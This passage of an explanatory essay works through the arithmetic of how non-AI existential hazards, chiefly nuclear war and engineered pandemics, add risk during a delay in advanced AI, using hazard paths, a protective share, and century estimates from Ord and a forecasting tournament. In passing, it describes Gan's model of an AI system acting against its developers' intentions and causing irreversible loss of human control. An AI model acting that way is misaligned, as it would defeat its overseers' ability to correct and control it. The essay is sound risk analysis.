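# How Non-AI Existential Hazard Changes During a Delay in Advanced AI

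## Background: what a delay in advanced AI leaves the world exposed to

Slowing the development of advanced AI gives people more time to make it safe, but it also lengthens the period in which a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could ruin humanity's future before advanced AI arrives and helps to prevent it. Advanced AI here means systems that match or beat human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including what writers call "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence". Suppose that companies, left alone, would build advanced AI in 2030, and that a slowdown moves the date to 2035. The years from 2030 to 2035 are the delay window. If a nuclear war ends civilisation for good in 2033, humanity may have lost a future that faster development would have saved. Someone weighing the slowdown needs to know how likely such an event is, and whether it becomes more or less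 likely during the delay.

Delaying advanced AI adds to the danger from other existential threats only if safe AI would protect people from them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that it would. A superintelligence that shared human aims could advise leaders on the likely results of world-scale decisions, help states avoid war and counter new bioweapons. If AI could do none of this, a nuclear war in 2033 would be just as likely with it as without it, and a delay would not add to the danger. The protective share is the fraction of non-AI risk that safe AI would remove. Nobody knows this figure, but the risk added by a delay is proportional to it, so if AI would remove half the non-AI risk, a delay adds half as much risk as it would if AI removed all of it.

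Bostrom compares the decision whether to delay advanced AI to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill her, but without it she runs a small risk of a fatal heart attack every day. She might still choose to wait a while if a better surgeon is on the way. Her daily risk rises slowly, and he expects the same for the world because powerful technologies other than AI will emerge. He doesn't say how much the world's risk will rise, and his basic timing model holds the death rate before AI constant.

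*The standard case for delaying AI* lays out the argument that delay is worthwhile because an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, while reaching the same technologies a few years late would lose very little. Even a modest reduction in AI risk would therefore justify a long delay, and slower development would provide that reduction by leaving more years for safety research. This argument leaves out every danger except AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) includes the other dangers and concludes that delay tends to lower total risk when the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it when AI risk is relatively low.

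That rule is only roughly right, because even a very high AI risk gives no reason to wait if extra years do nothing to reduce it. The case for waiting depends on how much safer AI becomes with each year of delay, compared with the danger of that year, and people disagree sharply about the first quantity. Advocates of a short, well-timed pause argue that safety researchers might otherwise have only a few months between the automation of AI research and the arrival of vastly superhuman systems, with perhaps 7 percent of the effort going to safety. Two years at 70 percent would give them about ten times the calendar time and ten times the share of effort. Sceptics reply that safety research relies on experience with new systems in real use, which a pause cuts off. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection a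 month of safety research provides. In his numerical scenario, a lab that gives all its computing power to safety halves the danger every 2.9 months, but he fitted that number to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than to data.

### Catastrophes that kill many people and catastrophes that end the future

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This definition follows *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012), which lists three kinds of failure besides extinction: a civilisation that collapses or stalls and never recovers, one that reaches advanced technology in a bad form that cannot be fixed, and one that does well at first and then permanently ruins itself.

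A catastrophe must be extremely severe to count as existential. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

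Many published forecasts concern catastrophes far less severe than an existential one. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a "Ragnarok" series of questions on global catastrophes, and the post *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* gives the series' threshold as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population. That would be over 800 million deaths, more than in any past catastrophe, but more than seven billion people would still be alive. Using the nuclear forecast from such a series as the yearly chance of existential catastrophe would therefore overstate the existential risk the world faces during a delay, possibly by a great deal.

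Wars that leave survivors also add to existential risk. A reply to the post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons comes from their indirect effects, because a war that wrecks the nuclear powers could end international cooperation, or release bioweapons while disrupting the defences against them. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving similarly holds that, for almost every such threat, events that kill a substantial fraction of humanity endanger the long-run future at least roughly as much as extinction events do. An estimator therefore needs both the chance of each disaster and the chance that its damage is permanent. The second is mostly guesswork because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh explains in *Extinction of the human species*, anything that could finish off humanity has either been very improbable historically or has never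 happened, so there is little historical data to calibrate against.

Bostrom observes that humanity has survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so one of them is unlikely to end it in the next hundred. The great bulk of the risk comes from human activity, and that risk can change during a delay. The rate of asteroid strikes will be the same in 2035 as in 2030, but the number of warheads, relations between nuclear powers and the cost of making DNA may all be different. A lecture that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May describes the risks as rising, and names nuclear weapons, climate change, AI and synthetic biology. That is hard to dispute as a comparison with the centuries before 1945, but it doesn't settle whether the risk will rise or fall over the next five or ten years.

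### Hazard, state risk and step risk

Hazard is the chance per year that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. If one in twenty of the boilers still working this winter will fail within a year, their hazard is 5 percent. The chance of an event over a longer period is slightly less than the sum of the hazards. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 12 percent over a year, but the chance of a catastrophe in that year is about 11 percent, because it can happen only once. The background hazard is the yearly hazard of existential catastrophe from every source other than advanced AI. A delay exposes the world to this hazard for longer.

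A state risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts. A family living in a house with faulty wiring runs a state risk, because every extra night adds a little more chance of fire. A step risk comes from a single transition. A traveller who has to cross an old rope bridge runs a step risk, because she crosses only once however long she waits, and she can make the crossing safer by mending the ropes first. Large nuclear arsenals on alert are a state risk, while the arrival of advanced AI is usually seen as mainly a step risk. A slowdown in AI therefore prolongs the world's exposure to state risks such as nuclear war, but gives people a chance to reduce the risk from AI.

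Recent economic work uses the same words for something else. In Gan's model, both kinds of danger come from AI itself. "State hazard" is the danger of having an AI model of a given capability in the world, where it can act against its developers' intentions for as long as it runs, and "step hazard" is the danger of training a stronger one. The catastrophe he models is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which excludes nuclear war and pandemics. His state hazard resembles the background hazard in that slower progress adds months of both, but his depends on which AI models exist. A slowdown that begins before anyone has built a dangerous model adds little state hazard, while the background hazard continues. The cap that the AI Futures Project has proposed, for example 1 percent of existential risk per company per month, is likewise a limit on the danger from AI development. Reading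 it as a background hazard would make a year of waiting look about a hundred times more dangerous than it does at the commonly assumed rates of around 0.1 percent a year.

### The flat price of a year

People who argue about pausing AI tend to summarize the downside of delay as one break-even number per year. A figure of 0.1 percent means that a year's delay is worth having if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Figures of both 1 percent and 0.1 percent circulate in online discussions, and they include quite different things.

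The 1 percent threshold for a year's delay is based on ordinary mortality. About 1 percent of the world's people die each year. If advanced AI would cure ageing and disease, each year of delay loses that 1 percent, and only an equal cut in the risk from AI would make up for it. (Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of 8.2 billion people, so 1 percent is on the high side.) This threshold makes sense for someone who cares about people alive today and gives little weight to later generations. It does not estimate the background existential hazard, because nearly all deaths come from old age and common illness, which do not threaten the survival of the species.

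Critics have attacked this trade on other grounds. A society that accepted a 1 percent chance of extinction every year in exchange for faster progress would have a 63 percent chance of going extinct within a century. Defenders answer that nobody proposes to make the trade every year, because advanced AI arrives only once and after that there is no more delay to avoid. The critics' calculation treats a step risk, which is taken once during a transition, as a state risk, which accumulates over time.

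The 0.1 percent figure does concern existential risk, but it covers more than the hazards that exist without AI. One participant in these debates gave it as the existential risk worth accepting, all things considered, to avoid a year of delay. A critic objected that no government would knowingly run a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner, and that something like 0.01 percent seemed closer to what a society would endorse. The original figure turned out to assume a government that was already holding AI back for years on safety grounds. Outside shocks, at a guess 1 percent a year, might upset that arrangement and leave powerful AI to be built under worse management. Without such shocks, the same person's figure fell to about 0.002 percent, fifty times lower. Most of the 0.1 percent therefore reflected a worry that delay could make the arrival of AI itself more dangerous.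 That is a real drawback of delay, but it means the figure can't be used to estimate the risk from nuclear war and pandemics alone.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also uses 0.1 percent a year, as a constant background extinction rate chosen to give readers a feel for the result. An example like this can easily become a convention. Whatever its value, a constant rate assigns the same risk to the first year of delay as to the tenth. It leaves out changes that would raise the risk, such as a new arms race or cheaper tools for making pathogens, and changes that would lower it, such as better vaccines.

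### How long a delay

The delays under discussion differ in length by a factor of hundreds or more. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face"). In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slower gains in capability, which Gan says could give safety work an extra year or two. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers halted, so Gan limits the delay to any milestone to twelve months. In Bostrom's model, which counts only the interests of existing people, the best wait is usually less than ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a global ban under a treaty of unlimited duration,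 though Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after some very long delay.

If the background hazard is a constant 0.1 percent a year and safe AI would have removed all of it, a two-week delay adds about 0.004 percentage points to the chance of existential catastrophe, a two-year delay adds 0.2 and a fifty-year delay adds nearly 5. The length of the delay also determines how much the assumption of a constant hazard matters. The assumption is harmless over two weeks in almost any circumstances, but over fifty years it implies that nuclear politics and biotechnology will be no more and no less dangerous in the 2070s than they are now.

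The delay window is measured between arrival dates, and a pause of a given length need not delay the arrival of advanced AI by the same amount. In Gan's equations, computing power keeps growing while a lab waits, so the lab works faster when it resumes. His scenario has computing power doubling every six months and a last stretch of development that takes 18 months at full speed. He assumes, for illustration, that quadrupling a lab's research computing doubles its pace. A lab that stops for a year at the start of that stretch and then goes back to its usual habits would finish only about five months late. A treaty that also froze the supply of chips would prevent the lab from making up time in this way.

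In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the universe will last so much longer than that. His calculation counts only the lost time, not the existential risk humanity would face during the delay. Even if that background risk were as low as one in a million per year, humanity's chance of surviving a ten-million-year delay would be about 1 in 22,000.

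## Calculating the cost of a delay when the hazard changes

The arithmetic in the ten-million-year example also works for a delay of one year or twenty, and for a hazard that changes during the delay. In that case, an estimator adds up a separate figure for each year instead of multiplying one yearly figure by the length of the delay.

### From yearly hazards to a chance of survival

If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 99.9 percent chance of getting through any one year. Its chance of getting through twenty years is the product of twenty factors of 0.999, or 98.02 percent. If the hazard differs from year to year, the factors do too, but the method is the same.

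For small hazards, the product is almost exactly exp(-H), where H is the cumulative hazard. The notation exp(-H) means about 2.718 raised to the power -H. Over twenty years at 0.1 percent, H is 0.02, and exp(-0.02) is again 98.02 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this formula in *Existential Risk and Growth* to model whether faster technological progress makes human extinction more or less likely. They draw the hazard as a curve over time, so H is the area under the curve.

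The chance of catastrophe is 1 - exp(-H), where H is the cumulative hazard. This is almost equal to H when H is small, so a cumulative hazard of 2 percent gives a probability of 1.98 percent. As H grows, the probability falls well below it. In Gan's scenario the hazard from AI reaches 1.20 a month by the end of development, and a month at that rate would bring about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe, not 120 percent.

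### What a delay adds

In the earlier example, companies would build advanced AI in 2030, but a slowdown moves the date to 2035. If the AI is safe when it arrives, the slowdown changes the hazard the world faces only between 2030 and 2035. Before 2030 the background hazard is the same with or without the slowdown, and after 2035 it is the same because safe AI has arrived in both cases.

Call the protective share s. Without the slowdown, AI removes the fraction s of the background hazard from 2030 onwards. With the slowdown, the full hazard continues until 2035. In each year of the window, then, the slowdown adds s times that year's hazard:

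added hazard = s × (sum of the yearly hazards in the delay window)

With a flat hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a protective share of 0.6, the total risk between 2030 and 2035 is 0.2 percent if AI arrives on time and 0.5 percent if it arrives late. The delay adds 0.3 percentage points, which is 0.6 times the 0.5 percent.

That figure is a fraction of the chance of a good future that humanity would otherwise have. Suppose a delay adds a hazard of 1 percent, and AI arriving after it would still have a 20 percent chance of preventing a good future. The background hazard then lowers humanity's overall chance of a good future from 80 percent to about 79.2 percent, a reduction of 0.8 percentage points. If the AI transition risk after the delay were 90 percent, the same hazard would lower the chance by only 0.1 points, because most of the worlds destroyed by a nuclear war would have been lost to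 AI anyway. When the transition risk after the delay is fairly low, the correction is small enough to ignore.

### Four hazard paths

The table below gives the added hazard, in percent, for delays that begin now, on four hazard paths. All four start at 0.1 percent a year, and the protective share is 1, meaning AI would have removed the whole background hazard. The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the starting figure, which comes from dividing guesses about the whole century into yearly rates, and the doubling, halving and jump were chosen to show how the calculation behaves. Where converting the cumulative hazard to a probability changes the rounded figure, the probability follows in brackets.

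| Hazard path | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Doubling every ten years | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 4.3 (4.2) |
| Halving every ten years | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| Flat, then ten times higher after year five | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5.5 (5.4) | 15.5 (14.4) |

The path makes no visible difference in the one-year column, but in the twenty-year column the loss is fourteen times as large on the most dangerous path as on the least dangerous one.

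Each delay in the table can also be expressed as the number of years at today's hazard that would carry the same total risk. Twenty years on the doubling path carry as much risk as 43 years at today's rate, and twenty years on the halving path carry as much as 11. Bostrom makes this kind of comparison for ordinary deaths. He estimates that if the rate of age-related decline were going to drop by 90 percent within five years, people could wait fifty years for AI with less risk of dying than in ten years under current mortality. Five years at the full rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it equal 9.5 years at the full rate.

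Gan works through a case in which the hazard from AI itself falls during a delay. A lab pauses development for twelve months, and the hazard from its existing AI model starts at 0.235 percent a month. At a constant rate, the pause would add 2.8 percent to the cumulative hazard. But safety research during the pause keeps lowering the hazard, so the pause adds only 1.8 percent, as much as seven and a half months at the starting rate would.

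### Short delays and long delays

A short formula explains the pattern. Call today's hazard h, the amount by which it rises each year g, and the length of the delay in years D. A hazard that rises in a straight line starts at h and ends at h + g × D, so its average over the delay is halfway between the two. Multiplying that average by D gives:

cumulative hazard = h × D + ½ × g × D²

The first term is the cost if the hazard stays flat, and the second is the cost of the trend. Doubling the delay doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

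On the doubling path, the hazard at first rises by about 0.007 percentage points a year. Over a one-year delay, this rise adds 0.0035 points to the 0.10 points of risk from a constant hazard, too little to show after rounding. Over ten years it adds about 0.35 points to 1.0, and over twenty years it adds 1.4 points to 2.0.

The formula is exact only when the hazard changes by the same amount each year. Over twenty years, it gives 3.4 percent on the doubling path, but the true figure is 4.3 percent because the yearly increase keeps growing. On the halving path, it gives 0.6 percent instead of 1.1 percent because a straight-line decline would take the hazard below zero after fourteen years. If the hazard doubles or halves in a decade, the formula is a fair guide for delays of up to about ten years. For longer delays, it is better to add up the hazard for each year.

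Treating a steadily changing hazard as flat gives an error of roughly half its yearly percentage change, multiplied by the number of years. A hazard that doubles in ten years grows by about 7 percent a year, so the flat estimate is about 3.5 percent too low for a one-year delay and about 17 percent too low for a five-year one. Neither error matters much when the starting figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so someone estimating the effect of a one-year delay that begins soon should spend all their effort on the level of the hazard. The trend matters a great deal for a twenty-year delay, because the total hazard over that period is four times as large if the hazard doubles every decade as it is if the hazard halves every decade.

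Uncertainty about whether the hazard will rise or fall can raise the expected risk from a delay. If doubling and halving are equally likely, the average non-AI existential risk over a twenty-year delay is 2.7 percent, compared with 2.0 percent if the hazard stays flat, because a rising hazard adds more risk than a falling one removes. For a one-year delay, the average is still 0.10 percent.

Over very long delays, the added risk depends mainly on how the yearly hazard changes. On the halving path, the yearly hazards shrink so fast that even an endless delay would add only a 1.44 percent risk of catastrophe, while on the flat path it would make catastrophe certain. More generally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite, which requires the world to become ever safer.

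*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the total yearly risk from natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics at 0.003 percent, and concludes that, on these risks alone, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk. This conclusion depends heavily on the hazard staying constant, in which case the total would be 3 percent. If the hazard instead doubled every century, a rise of 0.7 percent a year that would be far too slow for anyone to notice, the cumulative hazard over the thousand years would be about 4.4, and the chance of catastrophe would be nearly 99 percent. The paper does advise against such a long delay, because new technologies such as self-replicating nanotechnology might appear in the meantime. The arrival of such a technology would be a jump in the hazard path.

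The rule for smooth trends doesn't apply to a jump in the hazard. In the table, the jump comes after year five, so a five-year delay avoids it and adds 0.50 percent risk. A six-year delay adds 1.5 percent, because the sixth year alone adds twice as much risk as the first five combined. Misdating the jump by a year or two can make an estimate badly wrong, even if the average trend is exactly right.

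An unlikely jump in the hazard can matter as much as a steady trend. Over a ten-year delay, the jump in the table adds 4.5 points to the flat cost. A one-in-ten chance of such a jump therefore adds 0.45 points on average, about the same as the 0.44 added by a certain doubling of the hazard over the decade. People who argue about whether the background hazard is drifting up or down may be overlooking a larger part of the cost, the chance of a jump.

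### The hazard that counts is the hazard of the window

The table assumes that the delay begins now, meaning that advanced AI would otherwise arrive now. If AI would otherwise arrive in ten years, a one-year delay exposes the world to the hazard of the eleventh year instead of today's. A one-year delay that begins today has a cost of 0.10 percent on every path. If it begins in ten years, the cost is 0.21 percent on the doubling path, 0.05 percent on the halving path, and 1.0 percent after the jump.

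This makes the rule about short delays less reassuring. Although changes in the hazard during a short delay barely affect the delay's total risk, any change before it starts has its full effect. Even the two-week pause, which carries a risk of about 0.004 percent at today's assumed rate, would carry a risk of about 0.04 percent after the jump.

The example of a slowdown from 2030 to 2035 lies in between. If the paths in the table begin in 2026, the window runs from the fourth year to the ninth. The flat path still gives 0.50 percent, the doubling path gives 0.79 percent, and the halving path gives 0.32 percent. The jump path gives 4.1 percent because the window now includes four years at the higher rate, while a five-year delay beginning in 2026 would include none.

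The hazard may also jump close to the window. Bostrom points out that AI systems just short of general intelligence could spread the ability to make new bioweapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones, disrupt politics, or raise the stakes between rival countries until a major war breaks out. He thinks that if death rates change dramatically around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall, because medical advances have to go through clinical trials before they save many lives. He is discussing the death rate of people now alive, but every danger he lists could also raise the background hazard. AI would cause some of that increase, so an estimator has to count it as either background hazard or risk from AI, but not both.

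The formula assumes that safe AI starts to protect the world on the day it arrives. In practice, better vaccines, monitoring systems and treaties would take years to put in place, even with superintelligent help. If that took five years, delaying AI from 2030 to 2031 would delay the protection from 2035 to 2036, and the cost of the delay would depend on the hazard in 2035 rather than 2030. This makes no difference if the hazard is constant. If the hazard changes, it is better to measure the window between the dates on which protection would take effect with and without the delay.

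Finally, the hazard may depend on how far technology has progressed rather than on the date. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage, and a sudden leap forward removes the risk from the stages it skips. A slowdown across all technologies would keep the world at its present stage for longer. If a delay in AI also held up dangerous biotechnology, for example because the same software drives both, then a hazard that would otherwise have doubled in ten years might stay flat, and the total risk over a ten-year delay would be 1.0 percent instead of 1.4 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their result covers only changes that speed up or slow down every technology in step. If only AI is paused and DNA synthesis keeps getting cheaper, the hazard still changes with the date.

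They also describe why a hazard might rise and then fall. In a richer society, each extra purchase matters less and people have more to lose, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Growth first brings dangerous technologies and later pays for protection against them. The cost of a delay then depends on whether the hazard is rising, at its peak or falling during the delay. Nobody knows which stage the world is in now, or whether governments will behave like the far-sighted planner in the model.

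### The protective share

The table uses a protective share of 1 to make it easy to read. This gives the highest possible cost unless AI would do more to protect the world than remove these hazards. A lower share reduces every cumulative hazard in the table proportionally. If the share is constant over time, it doesn't change how the paths compare, so an estimator can work out the path first and debate the share afterwards.

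*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gets a share of 1 by defining an aligned superintelligence as one that would pose no existential risk itself and would be powerful enough to eliminate all other existential risks. This may turn out to be true, but it is an assumption about what such a system would be able and allowed to do. For example, a government with nuclear weapons might refuse to give any AI access to them.

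Bostrom's basic model implies that successful superintelligence would remove about 97 percent of a person's yearly risk of death. He assumes that people have on average 40 years left to live without superintelligence, or a yearly death rate of 2.5 percent, and that success would cut the rate to one in 1,400. Most of the improvement comes from curing ageing, so the 97 percent figure cannot be used to estimate how far AI would reduce the danger of nuclear war.

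The share of a hazard that safe AI would remove probably differs between hazards, so it is safer to apply the formula to each one separately and add the results. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear weapons account for 0.04 percent of today's yearly hazard and stay flat, while engineered pandemics account for 0.06 percent and double every ten years. Suppose also that safe AI would remove 30 percent of the nuclear hazard and 80 percent of the pandemic hazard. Over a ten-year delay beginning now, the nuclear hazard totals 0.40 percent, of which the delay adds 0.12 percentage points. The pandemic hazard totals 0.87 percent, of which the delay adds 0.69 points. Together, the delay adds 0.81 points. Using today's combined hazard of 0.1 percent and combined share of 60 percent would give only 0.60 points, partly because that ignores the growth and partly because AI is better at removing the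 hazard that grows.

For some hazards the share could be negative. AI that its makers control perfectly might still help a hostile state design better weapons, and delaying that AI would then reduce the hazard.

### Checking another person's estimate

Many estimates multiply a single yearly rate by the length of a delay. Estimators often apply a rate based on today's conditions to a delay that would begin in ten or fifteen years, which is correct only if the hazard doesn't change before then.

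A rate averaged over a long period causes the opposite problem. Gan's scenario is an extreme example, again for the danger from AI. At full speed the cumulative hazard over 18 months is 1.39, which averages 7.7 percent a month. But the hazard is about 0.5 percent a month in the first month and 120 percent at the end, so the average is about sixteen times too high at the start and about sixteen times too low at the end. The background hazard surely changes less steeply, but an average over a century covers far more change than an average over 18 months.

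Suppose the background hazard totals 10 percent over the next hundred years, rising in a straight line from 0.05 percent a year now to 0.15 percent a year at the end. In 2036 it would be 0.06 percent a year, so the hazard over a two-year delay beginning then would total about 0.12 percent. If safe AI would remove half of the background hazard, the delay would add about 0.06 percentage points of existential risk. Using the hundred-year average of 0.1 percent a year, and assuming that safe AI would remove all of the hazard, would give 0.2 percentage points, more than three times as much.

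In the same example, an estimator who used today's hazard and also forgot the protective share would get 0.10 percent. That is closer to the right answer, but only because the two mistakes work in opposite directions. Using today's rate makes the result too low when the hazard is rising, and leaving out the protective share makes it too high whenever the share is below 1. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the calculation is sound, so it is worth asking for the yearly hazards, the dates of the window and the protective share separately.

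## Turning estimates for a whole century into yearly figures

Hardly anyone publishes yearly hazards. The best-known estimates are totals for a century, from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives his personal guesses at the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source over the next hundred years. He put nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks at 1 in 30 each, and all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000. Spread evenly over the century, the first three add up to about 0.07 percent a year, not far from the customary 0.1 percent.

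In *The Precipice*, Ord asks readers not to treat these numbers as precise, because their purpose is to show "the right order of magnitude". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes this passage. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed four of the risks but gave no new figures. He had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none of the risks had changed by that much. He thought the nuclear risk had gone up and the climate risk had gone down. For pandemics he saw changes in both directions: companies had produced Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but AI language models might help more people make pathogens.

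He lowered his estimate of the climate risk for two kinds of reasons, which affect a hazard path differently. Countries had kept emissions below the worst projections, which lowered the hazard. Climate scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide, which showed that the hazard had probably never been as high as people feared. This second change lowers the whole path but gives no reason to expect a further fall next year.

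### One total, many paths

Hazard paths of very different shapes can add up to the same century total. Ord's 1 in 30 corresponds to a cumulative hazard H of 3.39 percent, because 1 - exp(-H) must equal 1 in 30. The table shows four shapes, in percent, each scaled to add up to 3.39 percent over the century, taken to run from 2020 to 2120.

| Shape of the path | Yearly hazard in 2020 | Total, 2020 to 2030 | Total, 2030 to 2035 |
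|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.034 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Doubling every twenty years | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0.029 |
| Halving every twenty years | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| Rising steadily from zero until 2070, then falling back to zero | 0 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is therefore consistent with a pandemic hazard of anywhere between 0.03 and 0.4 percent during a delay from 2030 to 2035. On the doubling path, more than half of the hazard falls in the century's last twenty years.

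Much of Ord's total probably belongs to the later decades. An even spread of the 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks assigns 0.034 percent to the current year, although a technology that nobody has invented cannot kill anyone this year. A participant in an online discussion of economic growth and existential risk made this point about a figure of 20 percent for the century, which was attributed to Ord and included AI. On this reading, most of the 20 percent reflects developments that Ord expects later in the century. The participant supposed, for the sake of argument, that the current rate might be 1 percent per century, or 0.01 percent a year, mostly from existing nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate.

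If the yearly hazard starts at 0.01 percent and grows at a constant rate, it has to double about every fifteen years for the total risk to reach 20 percent by the end of the century. That is much faster than most people would guess if asked directly, though much of the growth would come from AI, which the background hazard excludes.

The case for a steeply rising path is weaker for engineered pandemics than for unforeseen risks, because laboratories already work with dangerous pathogens and Ord considers their record of accidental escapes worse than people realise. Better defences may also lower the hazard before 2120. Anyone who has only a total for the century should therefore do the calculation with at least a constant and a rising path, and show how much the answers differ.

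### Natural hazards, where dividing by a hundred works

A constant yearly risk is the right assumption for asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the century therefore amounts to about 0.0001 percent a year, the rate that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, set a ceiling on the yearly rate using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years, without listing individual hazards. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so they rule out anything higher with great confidence. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be one in ten, and they call higher rates unlikely. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years, and applying the one-in-ten test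 to that longer record lowers the ceiling to 1 in 870,000 a year, or just over 0.0001 percent.

Only survivors can look back and count the years, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors modelled this bias and found that it changes the ceilings on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two if the ability to do science arises through a single chance step. In that case, a species that survived a high extinction rate by luck would most likely have become scientific early and would now see a short history. The bias would seriously weaken these ceilings only if science took a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which they find implausible.

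The ceiling on natural extinction risk covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk since prehistory. Natural pandemics don't fit this well, because air travel spreads new diseases faster, although vaccines and antibiotics reduce deaths. The fossil record shows whether species survived, but not whether an industrial civilisation would rebuild after a supervolcano. Even so, at the lowest ceiling a ten-year delay adds at most about 0.001 percent of extinction risk from natural causes, so estimates can usually leave them out.

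### Forecasts with several dates

Forecasts for several dates remove much of the guesswork, because subtracting the estimate for one date from the estimate for a later date gives the risk for the years between them. The largest set of such forecasts comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Among other things, they estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. The institute defined extinction as a population below 5,000.

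The 13 nuclear experts gave median answers of 0.02 percent by 2030, 0.12 percent by 2050 and 0.55 percent by 2100. Subtracting the 2030 figure from the 2050 figure leaves 0.10 percentage points for the twenty years from 2031 to 2050, or 0.005 percent a year. For probabilities above a few percent, converting each answer to a cumulative hazard before subtracting is better.

The table applies this method to the institute's nuclear forecasts and to the medians for other causes listed by Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute. Because the percentages are so small, the table gives chances in a million per year. The customary 0.1 percent is 1,000 on this scale. The first period runs from the end of the tournament to the end of 2030, just over eight years.

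| Event | Forecasters | To 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 1.2 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 24 | 50 | 86 |
| Extinction from natural causes other than disease | Superforecasters | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Extinction from all causes, including AI | Superforecasters | 12 | 145 | 141 |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 percent of people | Superforecasters | 610 | 670 | 450 |
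| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 percent of people | Nuclear experts | 1,230 | 1,230 | 980 |

The yearly hazard of nuclear extinction rises about tenfold in superforecasters' estimates and three and a half times in experts'. Spreading the superforecasters' total to 2100 evenly across the years gives 9.5 in a million a year, nearly eight times the yearly hazard they implied for the period to 2030. Using that average to estimate the risk during a short delay would have overstated it by the same factor.

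The last two rows don't support reading the rise as a forecast of a worsening nuclear standoff, because both groups held the chance of a nuclear catastrophe roughly steady until 2050 and lowered it afterwards. The two sets of answers are consistent only if nuclear catastrophes become far deadlier. The superforecasters' rates imply that about 1 in 500 nuclear catastrophes before 2030 would end in extinction, and about 1 in 35 after 2050. Yet the superforecasters who answered a question on arsenals expected only a modest increase, from 12,700 warheads in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040. Some forecasters may have had new kinds of weapon in mind. It seems at least as likely that people can't reliably tell a chance of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million, and that the forecasters chose small round numbers that grew with the date.

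The natural hazards are a rough check on this. The superforecasters' extinction rate for them is nearly constant, as it should be, and is below the ceiling implied by the fossil record. But their implied rate for natural causes killing over 10 percent of humanity doubles after 2030, from about 3 to 6 in a million a year, although asteroids are not expected to become twice as common. A twofold change between periods may therefore be noise. The rise in the experts' estimates of nuclear extinction risk is not much larger than that, and for the 44 experts from other fields the rate rises from 12 to 31 and then falls to 24.

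An estimator also cannot find the background hazard by subtracting the AI forecast from the forecast for all causes, because the tournament asked about the total separately, and medians of separate questions need not add up. The superforecasters' median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 1 percent from any cause and 0.38 percent from AI, which leaves 0.62 percent. Their forecasts for nuclear weapons, disease and other natural causes add up to only 0.09 percent. The remaining 0.53 percentage points could come from unforeseen dangers or simply from combining medians.

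### The missing dates for engineered pandemics

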